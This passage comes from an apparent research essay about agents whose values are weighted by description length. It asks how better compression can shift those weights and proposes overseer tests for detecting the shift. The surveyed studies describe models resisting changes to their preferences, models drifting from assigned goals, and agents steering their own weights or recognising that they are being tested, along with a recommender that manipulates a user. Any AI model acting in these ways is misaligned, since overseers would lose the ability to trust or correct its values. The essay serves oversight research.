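Pettigrew describes a further problem, in which he is deciding whether to adopt a child called Sophie. If he treats "being Sophie's parent" as a single outcome, it is worth 2 to all his selves and not adopting is worth 1, so he should adopt. But he could instead distinguish between Sophie being an introvert and being an extrovert. He expects his feelings about each possibility to change as he learns more about her personality over the years. If he gives equal weight to his selves at three different times, adopting is worth 0, so he shouldn't adopt.

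His remedy is to describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of his selves will care about. A prospective parent may be able to do this, but an agent can't if it expects to adopt concepts it doesn't have yet.

### Independence from the agent's steering

An agent can push its weights in a direction it likes by choosing which descriptions to look for, or by building a monument to shorten somebody's locator. One might therefore accept only the changes that would have happened without this influence.

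Carroll and colleagues define a system's influence by comparing how a person's reward function changes under the system's policy with how it would have changed if the system had done nothing. In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. He rates the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later showing at 100. A system that maximizes the sum of the ratings he gives at each step will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. The criterion rightly rejects this, even though Bob ends up satisfied.

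A change can be harmful even if the agent didn't intend it. An agent may change its description language by accident, or an outsider may reveal the seed of a pseudorandom string when it suits them.

Steering can also be good. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Giang, values seriousness in everything but would like to value it slightly less. His friend Gail strikes the right balance, and he knows that if he spends more time with her, his preferences will come to match hers. He would be changing his values on purpose, but that doesn't seem wrong. Similarly, an agent may study B because it suspects its estimate of B is poor, and its designers may be glad that it does.

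Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story behind an example, while keeping the mathematics the same, can make the influence seem desirable instead of sinister. If so, no criterion based only on weights and choices can determine whether a change is harmless, because that also depends on what the weights represent.

### Should better understanding change what an agent values?

People who come to understand the world better often care about different things, and many would say they should. New parents say that holding their baby taught them how important family is. Some people replace a collection of separate values with a simpler principle that explains them. If an agent's weights never responded to what it learned, they would continue to reflect its early ignorance. An agent that finds the key to an encrypted mind, for example, ought to start caring about that mind.

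The opposite view is that an agent's skill at compression has no moral significance. Discovering a pattern in a room number made one of the identical Joes count for far more than before, but nothing about Joe himself changed. Two agents with the same instructions but different compressors could rank the same people in opposite orders even if they agreed about everything in those people's lives.

The sceptical view seems right about weights that express care. The key to the encrypted mind matters because it reveals that the computer is running a person, and it would matter just as much if it didn't shorten any description. The origin of the elliptic-curve seeds mattered because it affected whether people should trust the curves, not because it saved bits. Both discoveries revealed something people already had reason to care about, and a shorter description that doesn't do this is no reason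 to care more.

Responding to shorter descriptions is easier to justify when the weights are probabilities. Someone who thinks simple hypotheses are more likely to be true has a reason to give a hypothesis more weight after finding a simpler way to state it. Designers may also want an agent's interests to change as its compressor improves, as Schmidhuber does for curiosity.

The table below applies the four criteria to the main kinds of goal. Its second column assumes that the designers really wanted the quantity they named.

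| Goal | Does it have a fixed target? | Are the consequences small? | Who approves of the change? | Is it free of the agent's steering? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True complexity, estimated by the shortest known description | Yes | Not reliably; 8 bits reversed the choice | Earlier and later agent, if both treat the weight as an estimate | No; the agent chooses what to search for |
| True complexity, with expected weights | Yes | Not reliably; remote possibilities can dominate | Earlier and later agent | Yes for fixed strings |
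| The agent's current best description, as the definition of the weight | No | Not reliably | Often only the later agent | No; the agent chooses what to search for |
| Care for people according to their shortest locators | Yes | Not for people with little weight | Earlier and later agent, if both accept locators as the standard | No; the agent can move people or build landmarks |
| Compression progress | No; interest fades by design | Yes, if it only guides exploration | Earlier and later agent, if the agent plans for the fading | No; the agent can make puzzles for itself |
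| Logical depth with a stated amount of slack | Yes | Not reliably; estimates jump both ways | Earlier and later agent, if both treat the depth as an estimate | No; the agent chooses what to search for |
| The simplest explanation of an owner's behaviour | No, if the target is what the owner wants | No; one bit can reverse the goal | Often only the later agent | No; the agent chooses which explanations to look for |
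| A goal translated into a new ontology | Yes, if both models contain the thing valued | Often, but splitting one kind into two can shift the shares | Unclear; the earlier agent may lack the concepts to judge | Mostly, if evidence forces the change |

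## How to detect a change in the weights

A change in an agent's weights leaves its instructions and code the same, so an overseer has to look for it in the description lengths and the agent's choices. The four tests below are proposals that follow from the theory, and nobody seems to have tried them on an agent that weights things by simplicity.

Suppose such an agent funds projects in a town. It gives each project a plug-in weight by the halving rule, multiplies the weight by the benefit the project offers, and picks the higher score. Engineers then give it a better compressor. The overseer's log covers five projects, with invented figures:

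| Project | Old length | New length | Saving | Old share | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 40 bits | 38 bits | 2 bits | 58.7% | 10.4% |
| School | 41 bits | 39 bits | 2 bits | 29.4% | 5.2% |
| Clinic | 43 bits | 35 bits | 8 bits | 7.3% | 83.4% |
| Road | 44 bits | 42 bits | 2 bits | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Bridge | 46 bits | 43 bits | 3 bits | 0.9% | 0.3% |

### Replaying past decisions

For the first test, the overseer keeps the old compressor and a record of past decisions, recomputes each decision with the new lengths, and lists the ones that change. The numbers in brackets are the benefits on offer. Scores are in units of 2⁻⁴⁶ for the old weights and 2⁻⁴³ for the new ones.

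| Options | Old scores | New scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well (1) or school (1) | 64 to 32 | 32 to 16 | Well both times |
| Well (1) or clinic (3) | 64 to 24 | 32 to 768 | Reversed, from well to clinic |
| School (2) or clinic (5) | 64 to 40 | 32 to 1,280 | Reversed, from school to clinic |
| Road (1) or bridge (3) | 4 to 3 | 2 to 3 | Reversed, from road to bridge |
| Clinic (1) or road (1) | 8 to 4 | 256 to 2 | Clinic both times |

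Three of the five decisions reverse. The new choices lose 62.5%, 37.5% and 25% of the score under the old weights, so the overseer can look at the worst reversal first. A single bit was enough to switch the choice from the road to the bridge, because that decision was already close.

The last decision stays the same, although the ratio behind it went from 2:1 to 128:1. A list of reversals can therefore miss large changes that no past decision exposed. The overseer can add made-up decisions and find the benefit at which the agent switches from one project to the other.

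The test can also give a false positive when something other than the weights has changed. A better compressor often comes with a better model of the world, which may predict that the clinic will treat twice as many patients. The overseer should therefore replay each decision with every combination of old and new weights and old and new predictions. The overseer should also hold the old compressor to the same number of steps as before, rather than the same number of seconds, because a faster computer would let it run more steps in the same time and compress better.

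### Reading the log of lengths

The second test needs only the lengths, so it can give a warning before the agent makes any decision. The overseer subtracts the typical saving, here 2 bits, from each project's saving. That leaves 6 bits for the clinic, 1 for the bridge and none for the others. Relative to the well's weight, the clinic's weight is now 64 times what it was, and the bridge's is twice what it was. The total variation distance between the old and new shares is 0.76, too large for the earlier bound to rule out a serious loss.

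An above-average saving doesn't guarantee a larger share. The bridge saved more than the well, but its share fell because the clinic saved much more.

A false alarm can also occur if the new compressor doesn't count a library of routines in its compressed lengths, because the projects that use the library will then seem to save the most. Both compressors must work on the same stored copy of each item, or the log will mix the effects of better compression with those of new records.

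The log can miss a change if the agent uses expected weights. In the earlier example, a failed search lowered project B's expected weight from 77.5 units to 46, but its shortest known description stayed at 43 bits. The overseer of such an agent has to log the probabilities as well.

### Could anyone have predicted the change?

The third test uses the history of the weights and what the agent knew before each change. If the weights are good estimates of fixed quantities, the agent shouldn't be able to predict whether they will rise or fall on average. Raw plug-in weights can only rise, so a long record of rises with no falls suggests that the agent is using them.

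Counting rises and falls isn't enough, though. Before the search for B's shorter description, there was a 15% chance that B's expected weight would rise by 178.5 units and an 85% chance that it would fall by 31.5. The average change was zero, but a fall was much more likely. If the agent ran ten independent searches with these odds on similar projects, there would be about a 20% chance that all ten would fail, and the overseer would see ten falls in a row even though the estimates were good.

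The overseer should therefore compare the average size of the changes. This can require a very long record, because a one-in-a-million discovery may account for most of an expected weight. Shares stay between 0 and 1, which makes them easier to test. But the overseer has to choose the right ones, because shares calculated from the ratio of expected weights drift predictably even when the estimates are good.

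A more specific test is to check whether projects gain share, on average, after the agent decides to study them. They should if the agent uses plug-in weights, since a project's raw weight rises only when somebody finds a shorter description of it. But a consistent gain can't show whether the agent meant to estimate true complexity or defined its goal by its latest descriptions.

### Planting a hidden pattern

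In the fourth test, the tester uses a secure generator to make an item that looks random, and keeps the seed secret. The tester measures how much benefit the item must offer before the agent prefers it to a reference project, then reveals the seed and measures again. Without the seed, the agent is unlikely to find the pattern early.

The tester can also choose the size of the saving. Suppose the description language includes the generator and the seed takes 128 bits. Ignoring a few bits of bookkeeping, a 136-bit output takes 136 bits to describe before the tester reveals the seed and 128 afterwards. Outputs of 130, 136 and 148 bits therefore give savings of 2, 8 and 20 bits. The result of the test is a slope:

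$$\beta = \frac{\text{change in } \log_2(\text{value of the item relative to the reference})}{\text{bits saved}}$$

An agent that follows the halving rule has a slope of 1, and an agent that doesn't care about description length has a slope of 0.

Revealing the seed gives the agent new information, so this test shows how the agent responds to a shorter description, not whether its own thinking would change its weights. To test the effect of thinking alone, the tester could reveal all but 30 bits of the seed at the start. The agent could then find the rest in at most about a billion trials, without any further facts.

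The agent might also favour the item just because the tester drew attention to it. As a control, the tester can plant a string of real coin flips and reveal an equally long message that does not help compress it. The planted string should also have no meaning, unlike the encrypted mind, so the agent has no other reason to care more. A low slope can mislead too, because an agent with expected weights may already have allowed for a hidden seed, or the agent may have realised it was being tested.

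### Better models compress better, but unevenly

Researchers have measured some components of reweighting in language models. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) turned models into lossless compressors using arithmetic coding, which gives shorter codes to data to which the model assigns higher probability. They compared versions of the Chinchilla model on one gigabyte each of several kinds of data, split into 2,048-byte pieces. The percentages below are compressed sizes relative to the originals, and the last column is calculated from them.

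| Data | 1 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters | Average saving per piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | 11.3% | 8.3% | about 490 bits |
| Images | 62.2% | 48.0% | about 2,330 bits |
| Speech | 24.9% | 21.0% | about 640 bits |
| Random data | 108.8% | 100.8% | about 1,310 bits |

Text shrank by 27% and images by 23%, but the larger model saved nearly five times as many bits on images as on text. Under the halving rule, replacing the small model with the large one would multiply an average image's weight relative to an average piece of text by about 10⁵⁵⁰.

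The last row would mislead an overseer who read the log carelessly. Neither model compressed the random data. The small one made it 8.8% longer and the large one only 0.8% longer, and the difference looks like a large saving. But an agent that stored such data uncompressed would save nothing by changing models.

These figures leave out the size of the models. When Delétang and colleagues included it, the large model's total for the Wikipedia text was about 140 times the size of the original. The best total, 17.7% of the original size, came from a network with only 3.2 million parameters. An agent that counted its whole compressor in every description would have no reason to adopt the large model for a gigabyte of data, so its weights wouldn't change.

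Later research supports the link between capability and compression. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) explains that training a language model minimises the average number of bits the model needs to encode text, so a model with a lower loss on some text compresses it better. According to *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), compression also correlates with performance on other tasks. An overseer could log learnable structure as well as length by using Finzi and colleagues' rough estimate of epiplexity, which is the area under a model's loss curve above its final loss.

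### The preferences models express

Do more capable models also have different preferences? Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They presented each pair in both orders and usually repeated each question ten times. They then gave each outcome an average utility and a variance, chosen to match the model's choices as closely as possible. The predicted probability that the model prefers x to y is

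$$\Phi(d/s)$$

where d is the average utility of x minus that of y, s² is the sum of their two variances, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Larger models had more consistent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Larger models also had more similar utilities and were more opposed to future changes in their preferences. Larger models usually compress better, but models of different sizes can also differ in their training data and fine-tuning, so we can't tell from this comparison whether reweighting caused the differences.

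The method has also attracted criticism. Some models kept answering "A" whichever outcome came first. Mazeika and colleagues treat this as indifference, partly because averaging over both orders makes the utilities fit better. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) instead varied the outcomes, writing seven versions of each of 100, from least to most desirable. Models then chose between each version and 30 other outcomes. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the comparisons passed on average. The test is strict, since a drop from 50% to 48% counts as a failure.

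Their results also show that thinking longer can change expressed preferences. With reasoning switched on, the pass rate rose from 25.3% to 58.2% for GPT-5.4-Nano and from 41.3% to 58.6% for GPT-5.4. It fell from 79.5% to 70.7% for GLM-4.5. Ajayi and colleagues didn't measure whether the models had found shorter descriptions of anything, so the cause could be ordinary reflection on the question.

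The task around a question can also affect the answer. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) asked five models to make similar choices while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script, or with no task at all. The broad ranking of outcomes hardly changed, but the exchange rates between them did. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. If these rates were ratios of weights, that would be a shift of about 1.3 bits with no improvement in compression. For the least stable 5% of pairs, the shift would typically be more than 5 bits. In a before-and-after test, a change of context could easily look like reweighting.

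An agent may not have a single set of weights to measure. Ford, Bahk and colleagues asked six models for numerical judgments about flights, apartments and hotels, and found that no single utility function could reproduce the answers (*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, 2026). Stated preferences may also not affect behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), seven models did no better work to bring about outcomes they had ranked high than outcomes they had ranked low.

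### Drifting away from an assigned goal

Researchers have also observed how models behave during long tasks. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each had a goal, such as maximising profit, and received news and emails that favoured the opposite goal, such as cutting emissions. The drift score measures how far the share of the budget spent on stocks that suited the assigned goal fell below the share in a run without this pressure, so a fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2. When the prompt stated the profit goal briefly, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. A more forceful prompt reduced them significantly.

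In other runs, the agent pursued a temporary goal before returning to its main one. Longer temporary phases led to more drift. To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with an equally long message that repeated a single token, and the agent usually drifted much less. When they instead filled the agent's past replies with meaningless sentences, drift rose with the number of such replies. They conclude that agents mainly copy patterns from their own record, although most of the correlations behind this conclusion weren't statistically significant.

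Newer models resist drift better, but not reliably. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found almost no drift in the newer models it tested under the original kind of pressure. But when each model took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted, several continued its mistakes, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. Most models recovered better when ranking patients in a simulated emergency room, so the result depends on the task.

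This drift could be a kind of reweighting. Delétang and colleagues found that language models compress data better after seeing more of it in the same context, so an agent on a long task may get better at compressing its own record while it drifts. But neither drift study measured compression, so their results can't show whether it is connected to the drift.

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two causes of drift. The goal may disappear from the agent's context, or it may remain there while the agent loses track of which object the goal refers to. Reweighting differs from both because it can happen even when the agent remembers its goal and every object. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), testers still lack a general criterion for separating drift from acceptable adaptation, such as changing priorities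 after new intelligence arrives. A high drift score therefore can't identify reweighting by itself.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies isolates reweighting caused by better compression. To isolate it, an experiment would need to improve an agent's compression while keeping its model, instructions and information about the world the same.

Researchers could give one language model 40 projects, each with a stated benefit and an unrelated data file. Twenty of the files, chosen at random, would contain a hidden pattern that a new compressor could use to save 8 bits. The other twenty would contain random bits. Some copies of the model would get the working compressor, and others would get a dummy that ran for as long but found nothing.

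Half the copies in each group would have instructions to weight projects by the simplicity of their files. Their slope should be close to 1 with the working compressor, which would confirm that the experiment can detect reweighting. The other half would only have instructions to do as much good as possible. A positive slope in this half would be more surprising, because the instructions would not mention description length.

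The researchers should measure how the agent divides its working time, since stated preferences may not affect its work. They should repeat the choices in several contexts and present the options in both orders. They should also ask the agent how likely each project is to succeed. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues combine a model's stated probabilities with its choices to estimate how strongly it seems to be trying to avoid different bad outcomes. A similar method could distinguish a change in weights from a change in beliefs.

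For each project i, let r_i be its value to the agent relative to a reference project, and let s_i be the number of bits saved. The researchers would then fit

$$\Delta \log_2 r_i = \beta s_i + c + \varepsilon_i$$

where c is a change common to all the projects and ε_i is noise. If the noise had a standard deviation of 2 bits, 40 projects would be enough to estimate the slope to within about 0.16. The copies with the dummy compressor would show how much the values change anyway.

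This design tests a tool that the agent uses. To study compression that a model learns in training, researchers could train some copies of a model on real gene sequences and others on the same sequences with the letters shuffled. Only the first group would learn patterns that help it compress real sequences. If that group then gave more weight to projects whose files contained gene sequences, but didn't rate those projects as more likely to succeed or more beneficial, better compression would be a plausible cause.
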